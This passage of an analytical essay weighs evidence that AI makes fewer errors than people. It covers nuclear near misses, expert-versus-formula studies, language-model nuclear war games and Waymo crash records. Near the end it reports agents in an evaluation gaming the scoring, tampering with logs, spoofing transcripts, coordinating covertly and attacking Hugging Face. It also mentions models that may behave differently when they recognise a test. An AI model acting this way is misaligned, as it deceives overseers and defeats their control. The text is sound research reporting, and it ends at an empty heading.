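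Suppose someone in 1949 had thought a yearly risk of nuclear war of 0.1% and one of 1% equally likely. After 77 years without a nuclear war, they should favour the lower figure by two to one, a modest shift for so much evidence. It would take about 3,000 years without a nuclear war to bring the upper limit down to 0.1% a year.

The risk of nuclear war has certainly varied over time, which makes the record even harder to interpret. If it was 0.1% in an ordinary year but 20% in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, the chance of getting through all 77 years without a nuclear war was about 74%. Avoiding war for that long therefore doesn't rule out a risk as high as one in five during the crisis.

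The survival argument assumes that AI's decisions will prove no worse than people's. Even if that is true, AI could still carry a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, in addition to the existing risk from nuclear war. If the risk of nuclear war alone is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it for a century is about 37%. Adding an independent 1% yearly risk from AI lowers the chance of avoiding both to about 13%.

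### The histories nobody is left to write

Another reason to distrust a clean record is that nobody would be here to count a nuclear war that had killed everyone. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this kind of bias in their 2010 paper "Anthropic Shadow". People can only look back on a past that allowed them to exist, so they will tend to underestimate the risk of disasters that would have prevented their existence.

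If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 1% yearly risk of a war that leaves no survivors, about 460 would still have historians after 77 years, and all of them would report that no such war had happened. If the risk were 0.1%, about 930 planets would still have historians, and they would report the same thing. A historian who knows only that their own planet has had no such war can't tell from this whether its yearly risk was 1% or 0.1%.

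One objection is that survival is still evidence of safety, because the historian knows that they are alive, and more people are alive to ask the question where the risk is low. The philosopher John Leslie gave the example of a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and survives because every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Philosophers still disagree about when a person's own existence counts as evidence in this way.

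A more practical objection is that most nuclear wars would leave witnesses. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that nuclear war is a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one, and the RAND researchers likewise expected survivors. How much this matters can be worked out. Let P be the chance of a nuclear war over some period and Q the chance that such a war leaves anyone to record it. Among the histories that someone survives to write, the share containing a war is

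PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 90%, the share is 47%, so the surviving records are only slightly too reassuring. If Q is 10%, the share falls to 9%, and the records are far too reassuring. Q is probably high for nuclear war, so the absence of even a small nuclear exchange since 1949 is real evidence, and the selection effect requires only a minor correction to the nuclear record. The correction would be much larger for any danger that leaves no survivors, including the AI catastrophe that Hubinger described.

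### Safeguards or luck

Brown thought the 1979 alarm was reassuring on the whole, because people had overridden a computer's mistake before it could spread. He had good reason to think so, since in all three near misses someone checked the alarm against a different source. Arkhipov looked at what the American ships were doing, NORAD's officers used their satellites and radars, and Petrov heard from the other operators.

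The layers above them also worked in ordinary times. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that in 1979 and 1980 American command centres held between 1,500 and 2,000 conferences a year about possible missile launches. The centres judged fewer than 100 a year to be potential threats to North America, and none reached the level that would have brought in the president. Restraint may also have had simpler causes. The political scientist John Mueller has argued that the great powers had little wish to fight another major war in any case.

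But chance also helped stop these events. A signalling officer happened to be blocking a stairway, and Petrov happened to be on duty. Petrov himself said the authorities were lucky that he was. Lewis and colleagues observe that people often prevented disaster by disobeying their instructions, but system designers can't count on the right person disobeying. The 1979 alarm also came when tensions were fairly low. Sagan suggested that officers might have reacted more drastically during a serious dispute with Moscow, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

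The two readings mostly concern different conditions. There is decent evidence that the safeguards worked in calm periods, when they handled thousands of alarms, but far less about how they perform in crises, because there have been so few. Baum and colleagues explain that high tension makes some kinds of false alarm more frequent and also makes people more likely to believe them. Tension is therefore a common cause of failure, like the shared errors of the three approvers, so multiplying the safeguards' failure rates from quiet years would greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail in a crisis.

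On the same day that B-59 surfaced, for example, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace on its way to Alaska. Soviet fighters went after it, and the United States sent two fighters to escort it home. The American fighters were carrying nuclear missiles because of the crisis, and each pilot was alone in his cockpit, so no one could have stopped him from firing.

### What carries over to AI

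In 1962 one person made a mistake and another corrected it, while in 1983 a person overruled a computer's mistake. In 1979 nobody established whether a person or a machine was at fault, and people used other machines to recognise that the alarm was false. The record therefore reflects how people, machines and procedures worked together, and doesn't provide a human error rate to compare with an AI's. It also stops being a good guide once any of the three changes substantially.

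An AI system in Petrov's position would have trusted the computer and reported an attack if its developers had trained it to follow the protocol. If they had instead trained it to weigh all the evidence, it might have given proper weight to the missing radar contacts within a second, without freezing as Petrov did. The historical record doesn't show which is more likely, though experiments with language models in simulated nuclear crises offer some evidence.

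In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that reduced the human role in a nuclear launch. It could launch a semi-automatic strike if nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the country's leaders had been lost, but a few officers in a deep bunker still had to take the final step. No nuclear power has yet faced a real crisis without a person at that step.

A deeper limit is that nobody in these incidents wanted a nuclear war. Savitsky, the officers at NORAD and Petrov all wanted to know whether an attack was real, and good information was enough to make them stop. A misaligned AI system might have good information and go ahead anyway. Seventy-seven years of corrected mistakes are very weak evidence about that case, because they tested how well institutions inform people who want to avoid disaster.

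NORAD's officers could reject the false attack warning in 1979 because they could compare the display with the satellite and radar readings. If an AI system combined those readings into a single assessment, officers might see only its conclusion. They would still be in charge, but they could no longer make the comparison that showed the 1979 warning was false.

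## Experiments that put people and AI before the same decisions

Researchers can give people and machines the same case and compare their decisions, though they can't repeat Petrov's decision with a machine in his place. Psychologists were making such comparisons long before language models existed, and their results are the best available evidence for the substitution argument.

### Formulas against experts

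Hill and Gerras's evidence that simple formulas do as well as experts or better goes back to Paul Meehl's 1954 book. The book reviewed twenty studies of predictions about outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, according to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*. Kahneman recalled that clinical psychologists responded with "hostility and disbelief".

In a fair comparison, both sides work from the same facts. For example, a psychologist might look at a prisoner's age, past convictions and conduct in prison, and form an overall impression of whether he will reoffend. A formula gives each of those facts a fixed weight and adds up the results. The researcher then waits to see whether the prisoner reoffends.

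Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies that compared experts with formulas at predicting human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The pattern held regardless of the task or the experts' experience. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had also interviewed the person.

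This advantage is robust but modest. If experts were right in 70 cases out of 100, a formula that was 10% more accurate would be right in 77, cutting errors from 30 to 23. That improvement is well worth having for a parole board with thousands of cases, but it is much smaller than the tenfold difference in the example of the three approvals. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a survey of research in psychology, medicine, forensics and finance that put the advantage at 0.12 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that statisticians conventionally call small.

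Newer methods do not always widen the gap between models and people. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, a machine-learning model and clinicians both predicted which patients would stop injuring themselves. The model was right 67% of the time and the clinicians 63%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians were no more accurate when they felt more confident, and they showed no sign of improving as they treated more patients.

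Measuring an error rate always takes many similar cases with known outcomes, and comparing people with AI on the same decisions also requires a question fixed in advance. A statistical formula usually gets its weights from such cases, so it can hardly be built without them. Nobody could fit a formula to predict which crises between nuclear powers end in nuclear war, because no such crisis has ended in one.

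The formulas in these studies also depend on human judgment. Several researchers have proposed that people should choose which facts matter and let the formula combine them. In an unfamiliar crisis, choosing the facts may be the hardest part. One of Petrov's reasons for doubt was that the alert looked too clear, and probably no one would have listed that as a predictor beforehand.

### Scatter between judges

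In *Noise*, their summary of a book they wrote with Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein attribute much of the success of formulas to consistency. They use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. In one study of criminal sentencing, the average sentence was seven years, and the difference between two randomly chosen judges was 3.5 years. A University of Chicago podcast describes a 1981 study in which 200 judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously on a prison term in only three.

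Insurance underwriters, the staff who set premiums, also vary in their judgments. In Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, Kahneman says people generally expect about 10% variation between underwriters, but he and his colleagues measured 55% at one company.

Removing this scatter can make a formula more accurate than people even if it is more biased. Suppose judges' sentences are a year too long on average, with a standard deviation of two years. Their average squared error is 1² + 2², or 5. A formula that makes every sentence 1.5 years too long has a squared error of 1.5², or 2.25, less than half as much. But it is too harsh on every defendant, and it removes the disagreement between judges that might have alerted someone to a problem.

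These figures make a human baseline harder to define, because the same program can look lenient compared with one judge and harsh compared with another. A fair test needs many people, and ideally each would answer more than once.

Sibony and Sunstein describe algorithms as "noise-free", because the same inputs should produce the same outputs. That is true of Meehl's formulas but not of language models as people usually run them, as the hot-mess study showed. Much of the classic case for machines therefore needs new evidence before it can be applied to language models.

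### Professional work

Language models can do work that has no formula, such as drafting a legal brief or a care plan. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tested them on tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations had based on their own jobs. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in just under 48% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for GPT-5.2.

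This is much closer to real work than predicting parole violations, and it supports the substitution argument for a wide range of office tasks. But a win rate counts a slightly clumsy spreadsheet the same as a dangerous piece of medical advice. OpenAI also had experts grade how bad GPT-5's losing work was. Most of it was usable or merely poor, but about 3% was rated catastrophic, a label for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice that could cause physical harm. GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, so a little under 2% of all its work was rated catastrophic.

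A model could therefore come fairly close to professionals on average and still produce something harmful about once in every 60 tasks. We do not know whether professionals do better, because the experts did not grade the human work for catastrophes in the same way. The later win rate also does not show how the frequency of severe failures has changed. If 3% of GPT-5.2's losses were catastrophic, just under 1% of all its work would be catastrophic. If its developers had mainly removed harmless failures, that share might hardly have fallen.

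"Catastrophic" here means harm to a client or a patient, so even a precise figure would not measure the risk to humanity. Researchers have used war games to study decisions closer to that risk.

### Experts and language models in one crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) was the first close comparison of national security experts with language models. It is mostly of historical interest now because it used older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o), but no later experiment described here has a comparable group of human players.

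The 214 experts formed 48 teams that advised the American president in a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait, where an American carrier group faced a swarm of Chinese militia boats. In the first round, the teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams decided what to do next. The two rounds offered 21 possible actions. The language models played separate games, in which a single model wrote the discussion of an entire six-person team and then gave the team's decisions. The researchers ran 80 of these games for each version of the experiment.

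Lamparth and colleagues compared how often the experts and each model chose each action. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 of the 21 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. On this count the newer models were less like the experts. (With only 48 human teams, a moderate difference could also go unnoticed, so some of the matches may not be real.)

But behaving like an expert is different from being right, and nobody could count either side's errors because the researchers designed the crisis so that no action was best. The experiment can show that people and models act differently, which matters to anyone considering replacing one with the other, but it cannot test the claim that AI makes fewer errors.

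The count of matching actions also gives a production order and an attack equal weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, yet it was the most likely of the three models to fire on the Chinese boats. The president's instructions were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Including these instructions in the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire more often. But all three models were more likely than the experts to choose to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not more aggressive in every respect.

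The simulated discussions were poor because the players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed. Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players had to discuss their way to an agreement did not change it. The researchers then described all the players on a team either as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Neither description made a statistically significant difference to the team's actions.

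The simulated teams behaved much the same whatever temperament the researchers gave them, so a government that wants a cautious AI adviser may not get one by describing a cautious temperament to the model. Temperament can make a great difference in people, as it probably did aboard B-59, and a navy can try to choose calm officers. Later models may well follow such descriptions better, but a government would have to test them.

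### Nuclear crises between AI models

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a much harsher test, *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals, in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced its intended action and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

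No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. The models de-escalated only by using less violence. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to where they had been before the crisis, which they chose 45 times, or in about 7% of their decisions.

Payne reports that 95% of the games saw tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes on military targets rather than an all-out attack. This figure may be slightly too high because of how he ordered the options. The two strongest threats, a threat against major cities and a final warning, rank above actual tactical strikes. A model that threatened cities without firing anything would therefore count as having reached the level of tactical use. The next table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level or went beyond it. (A game between two copies counts as two.)

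| Model | Nuclear signals or higher | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The second column includes both use and threats, and the third is almost entirely threats. Claude threatened cities more often than the others did but never started an all-out war.

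The 95% figure (20 of 21 games) combines nuclear threats with nuclear strikes. Payne mentions three occasions when a model made one of the strongest threats although neither side had used a nuclear weapon, so at most three of the 20 games can have involved threats alone. That leaves at least 17 of the 21 games, or 81%, with a nuclear strike.

All-out war happened three times, and a model chose it only once. The other two wars came from a rule meant to imitate the confusion of a real crisis. Whenever a model took a nuclear action, even a mere signal, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with something one to three steps higher. Only the model that had suffered the accident knew about it. In one game GPT-5.2 issued a final warning, and in another it ordered several tactical strikes. Accidents turned both into all-out war. (A few of the paper's own footnotes say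 that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, which its main text corrects.)

GPT-5.2's choices were dangerous even though it reached all-out war only by accident. It chose to go as far as a final warning, and because all-out war was the next step, any accident at that point would start one. The chance of that was at least one in twenty.

In another game, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war on the fourth turn. According to its briefing, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and the side that struck first would probably survive.

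That briefing points to a larger problem with treating these games as a forecast. The rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated than its opponent, and a big enough lead won the game. Several briefings also warned that backing down would be disastrous. A real leader who used a nuclear weapon could not count on gaining anything. The games are good evidence that these models would use nuclear weapons when the situation seemed to reward it, but weaker evidence of what they would do otherwise.

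GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of limited nuclear use 17% of the time and lost all four of its matches against other models. With one, it reached that level every time and won six of eight matches. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Even so, testing GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have made it seem very restrained.

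GPT-5.2's opponents made much the same mistake. In one twelve-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and treated GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

Payne calls the rate of nuclear use in his experiment remarkably high by historical standards, but the experiment had no human players. History is a poor substitute for them because nobody dies in a simulation, and people playing under the same rules might also have used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues note that when the American military tried replacing human players with computer models in early war games, play became more "rational" and nuclear use increased. This suggests that people are more reluctant than computer models to use nuclear weapons, though those early programs had little in common with a language model.

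### Asking the same question five times

In August 2026 researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American policy institute, and the company Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a test with no opponent and nothing to win. About half of its 151 short scenarios concerned how far to escalate in a crisis, and the rest concerned arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping others from acquiring them. The researchers put different real countries in the decision-maker's role and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

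In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

Under 2% and at least 81% look irreconcilable, especially as GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. But the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of games. One of Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions a turn, or about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

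1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

Payne's models were also more extreme per decision. He counts 28 decisions at or above the level of limited nuclear use that came before a game's final turn. Even if both sides had also reached that level in the final turn of every game, the total would be 70 of about 650 decisions, or 11%, including threats against cities. So most of the models' decisions in the games that ended in nuclear strikes were not to use nuclear weapons. Even if the rate is low for a single piece of advice, the risk over a whole crisis can be high.

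The most important result for the substitution argument is how often the models contradicted themselves. A model's five answers to an escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent, with full agreement on 25% of prompts. Gemini was the most consistent, with 72%, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

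Some of this variation comes from how Jensen and colleagues ran the test. They shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that makes a model's choice of words fairly random. A less random setting would make the answers more uniform but no better, because the model would largely be settling on one of the answers it might have given anyway. Asking several times and taking the most common answer is probably better, as it is with doctors.

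The country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than the added pressure did. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the best advice might differ. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the effect was not significant for most models.

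The differences between models also depended on the subject. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis but refused arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven models. In scenarios about acquiring nuclear weapons, nearly all of every model's answers were against it. A model's reassuring score on one kind of nuclear question is therefore weak evidence of how it would score on another.

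This study had no human baseline either, because experts disagree so much that Jensen and colleagues would have needed a great many of them. The research on judges is not a substitute, because it compared 200 different people, who agreed on three cases out of 16, while the 43% figure describes one model answering repeatedly. The closest human equivalent is what Sibony and Sunstein call occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgement from day to day. Nobody has measured that for nuclear experts on these scenarios, and the experts might be less consistent than the models.

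### From a simulated crisis to a real one

To get from any of these results to a rate of real disasters, someone would have to multiply several numbers:

The expected number of disasters per year is the number of crises per year, multiplied by the number of recommendations per crisis, the chance that a recommendation is disastrous, the chance that people follow it, and the chance that nothing else stops it.

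The experiments estimate the third number under artificial conditions. Hellman's estimates for the first number give about 0.02 serious crises a year (0.06 × 0.33). If an AI system made one recommendation per crisis, with a 2% chance that it called for a nuclear strike, it would recommend a strike about once every 2,500 years. If staff asked for 500 recommendations during one crisis, they should expect ten to call for a strike at the same rate. Neither figure is a forecast. They differ so much because the number of strike recommendations depends on how people use the system, which tests of the model alone can't determine.

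The last two numbers also depend on people. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If they keep their word, a model will act as an adviser, and the useful comparison is between officers with and without its advice. A model that recommends a strike once in fifty times might do no damage, because the officers would be horrified and ignore it. But a model could do harm without ever recommending a strike if it made a false report sound certain, as in the case of the Chinese ship. None of the three experiments put people and a model on the same team.

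Like other AI baselines, these results go out of date. Nobody could have predicted from GPT-3.5 alone that GPT-4o would match the experts on fewer actions. Payne expected newer versions to replace his models shortly, and they have. A later model might be calmer, or it might recognise a contest between "State Alpha" and "State Beta" as a test and behave differently in a real crisis. (Human players know they are in a game too, but they have usually had careers in which colleagues could watch them make real decisions.)

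Researchers could test the substitution argument more directly by asking questions that have right answers, such as whether a warning of a missile attack is genuine. They could generate thousands of simulated sensor readings, some from attacks and some from faults, and have experienced officers and current models judge them, separately and together. This would recreate the conditions under which Meehl's formulas did so well, and the models might easily outperform the officers. But the experiment would measure only mistakes, so it would not show whether the models were misaligned.

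## What deployed systems show: driverless cars and AI agents

Human drivers and driverless cars already face the same decisions in large numbers on American roads, and the police and the companies operating the cars record many of the results. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to several other cities. Its record is the best evidence from everyday use that a machine can make fewer errors than people.

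### How Waymo compares with human drivers

The newest peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, examines 127 million miles that the company's cars had driven without a human driver by September 2025, in the counties that include Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

The human benchmark combines 2023 records of crashes and miles driven in the same counties with detailed traffic counts from Inrix, a traffic-data company, to estimate how often people crash per mile at different times of day, on weekdays and at weekends. Between midnight and 4 a.m., people crash at roughly two to six times their average rate. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) puts the overnight share of its cars' driving at four times that of the average person. People who drove where and when Waymo's cars did would have crashed at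 1.41 to 1.71 times the average rate.

Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes than that matched group, counting every crash regardless of fault:

| Crashes that involved | Waymo's rate compared with people's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| An airbag going off | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

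Waymo estimates that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. An 82% reduction then implies about 80 crashes instead of about 440. Without the matching, the reduction would have been between 69% and 75%, so the choice of benchmark considerably changes the size of the result, though not its direction.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Robotaxi companies and human drivers report different kinds of crashes. Until 2025, a company had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot, whereas about half of all human crashes are never reported to the police. To account for this difference, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reviewed accounts of 736 robotaxi crashes and judged that a reasonable person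 would or might have reported 22% of them.

Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Per mile, the Waymo cars were 91% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle and 40% less likely to be hit from behind. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

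Both comparisons depend on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies publish little or none, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

Jang (2026), *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. This fits an earlier Waymo study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

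### What the crash figures leave out

Some of the apparent advantage comes from empty cars. In Jang's data, 66% of human crashes injured someone, compared with 28% of driverless ones. But about half of the driverless cars in those crashes were empty. When the driverless car was occupied, 44% of crashes injured someone. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in how often a crash caused an injury. They should affect the airbag results less, because a hard enough collision sets off an airbag even in an empty car. The reduction in airbag deployments was just as large.

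The companies write the crash reports themselves, so the wording is another weakness. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from these descriptions. The recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of those that way. Jang thinks the companies' descriptions biased the model's classifications, and relied on the contact records instead.

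Neither comparison yet shows how often the cars kill people. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule for clean test runs, a fleet would have to drive about 210 to 270 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower than the human one. A single fatal crash, whoever caused it, would raise that requirement by more than half. Waymo had driven about 220 million miles by March 2026, according to EVwire, and the company says fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison.

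A national average would be a poor benchmark. Waymo's researchers found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis had 8.4 times as many fatal crashes per mile as those in Boston.

### Why the human baseline works for driving

Driving meets the three conditions for a good baseline unusually well. People and driverless cars make similar decisions because they use the same streets under the same rules, and researchers can adjust for time of day and location. Both have also driven enough miles for researchers to count their common errors.

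Errors by human drivers and driverless cars have similar, limited consequences. A crash can kill several people but can't destroy a city, so a very bad error does perhaps thousands of times as much harm as a dented door, not billions. That range is narrow enough for the average harm per error to be a meaningful measure.

There is also time to correct a bad driverless system. As Teoh and colleagues point out, two crashes shut down entire driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Those crashes were terrible for the people involved, but the harm was limited enough that society could learn from them.

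A driverless car also has a narrow job and little opportunity to pursue another aim, so mistakes account for nearly all the danger. The substitution argument therefore works here. On the present evidence, replacing an average driver with a Waymo car reduces injuries on the streets where Waymo operates.

### When a whole fleet stops

The crash rate still misses failures that affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for a person at the company to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog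 built up, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to state regulators, reports that the 829 Waymo cars in the affected area stopped for more than two minutes a total of 1,593 times. (A summary of a later hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stoppages with cars.) In 96% of cases the car eventually moved off by itself. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one member of staff spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

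City officials acknowledge they can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure" and did not blame the cars' driving.

An example shows how a safeguard that works every day can fail like this. Suppose 800 cars each request help once every two hours, and 20 staff can each answer one request a minute. About seven requests arrive each minute, which the staff can easily handle. Then a power cut makes every car request help once every ten minutes. Now 80 requests arrive each minute, and the queue grows by 60 a minute until the power returns or the cars stop sending requests. The cars may be driving as well as they did the day before, but this is another case where a shared cause defeats a safeguard, because the power cut makes all the cars need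 the same small group of people at once.

Human drivers also get stuck in power cuts, but they don't all have to wait for a reply from the same office. Waymo's excellent crash rate doesn't count stalled cars, so even the delayed ambulance would not have changed it. According to the filing, this kind of risk grows with the size of the fleet, and San Francisco has to plan for earthquakes as well as blackouts. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how many remote staff it had per car.

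The cars also share software, so they can share its faults. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road that it could not cross, and the company recalled 3,791 vehicles that might make the same mistake, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026). Shared software also means that a single correction can reach every car, whereas nobody can correct every human driver overnight. But less than two weeks after Waymo sent its first correction to the whole fleet, another car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company suspended service in five cities, The Next Web reports.

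### One fatal error in ten billion decisions

Before driverless taxis were common, people had used road deaths to make a broader claim about human reliability. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from the rough figure of one death on American roads per 100 million miles. It assumes that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile. People then make one fatal error in

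100,000,000 × 100 = 10,000,000,000 decisions,

or one in ten billion. A very good language model at the time, which researchers had tried to make as dependable as possible, still failed about three times in 100,000. The post argues that researchers had been judging AI by its average performance, while driving requires matching people's worst-case performance, and that this was why self-driving cars had taken so long.

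The post offers the number as a rough estimate, which depends heavily on the assumed 100 decisions per mile. One commenter objected that drivers make many small decisions per mile, not 100 life-or-death ones, and can easily correct most of the bad ones with another decision. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the lane steers back. If a driver faces a decision that could kill someone only once every 100 miles, the same number of deaths implies one fatal error per million such decisions, a rate 10,000 times higher than the post's estimate.

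Other commenters gave some of the credit to engineers, who have spent a century designing roads and cars to make drivers' mistakes less likely to kill. American police record about 2.1 crashes per million miles, or more than 150 for every fatal one at the rates above. Many of those drivers presumably survived because of a seat belt or a crash barrier rather than good decisions. The one-in-ten-billion figure therefore reflects the combined safety of drivers, cars and roads, much as the nuclear record reflects that of people, machines and procedures.

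The Waymo comparison still holds, because the assumed number of decisions cancels out when both sides drive the same miles. The assumption matters when someone compares a driver with a system doing a different job, such as writing text or running an experiment, because the choice of what to count as a decision can then change the result by several powers of ten.

Commenters also disagreed about which people to use as the baseline. One thought a driverless car should have to beat a rested, attentive driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting. Another replied that the average is the right standard if the cars replace everyone, since they would replace the drunk drivers too. The choice affects how to interpret the Waymo results, because some of the human crashes between midnight and 4 a.m. involve alcohol. Comparing the cars with human drivers at the same hour is a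 fair way to estimate how many injuries the cars prevent, but it doesn't show that the cars drive better than a sober taxi driver.

The post calculates that Americans have about one accidental gun death for every 20 million rounds of ammunition sold, which makes shooters look very reliable. A commenter pointed out that this leaves out suicide and murder. The reply was that intentional killing is more like misalignment than error. That is a reasonable way to define an error rate, but the resulting rate doesn't count the people gun owners shoot on purpose.

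### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI agents doing damage on their own initiative began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents through a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to isolate a system from everything outside. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of these agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

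METR published its findings in August, after two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any task in the evaluation. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, including by trying to tamper with logs.

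According to The Decoder, OpenAI at first reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions. METR's investigators concluded that the main apparent motive was to learn how the scoring worked. "Motive" here means the result that the agents' messages and actions were directed towards, whether or not the agents have feelings or desires. The difference matters because locking away the answers would not stop an agent that was trying to learn how the scoring worked.

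noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Spoofed transcripts are a more serious problem than a robotaxi company's favourable description of a crash, because investigators can check that description against the damage to the car, while the transcript is often the main evidence of what an agent did.

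### Anthropic's incidents

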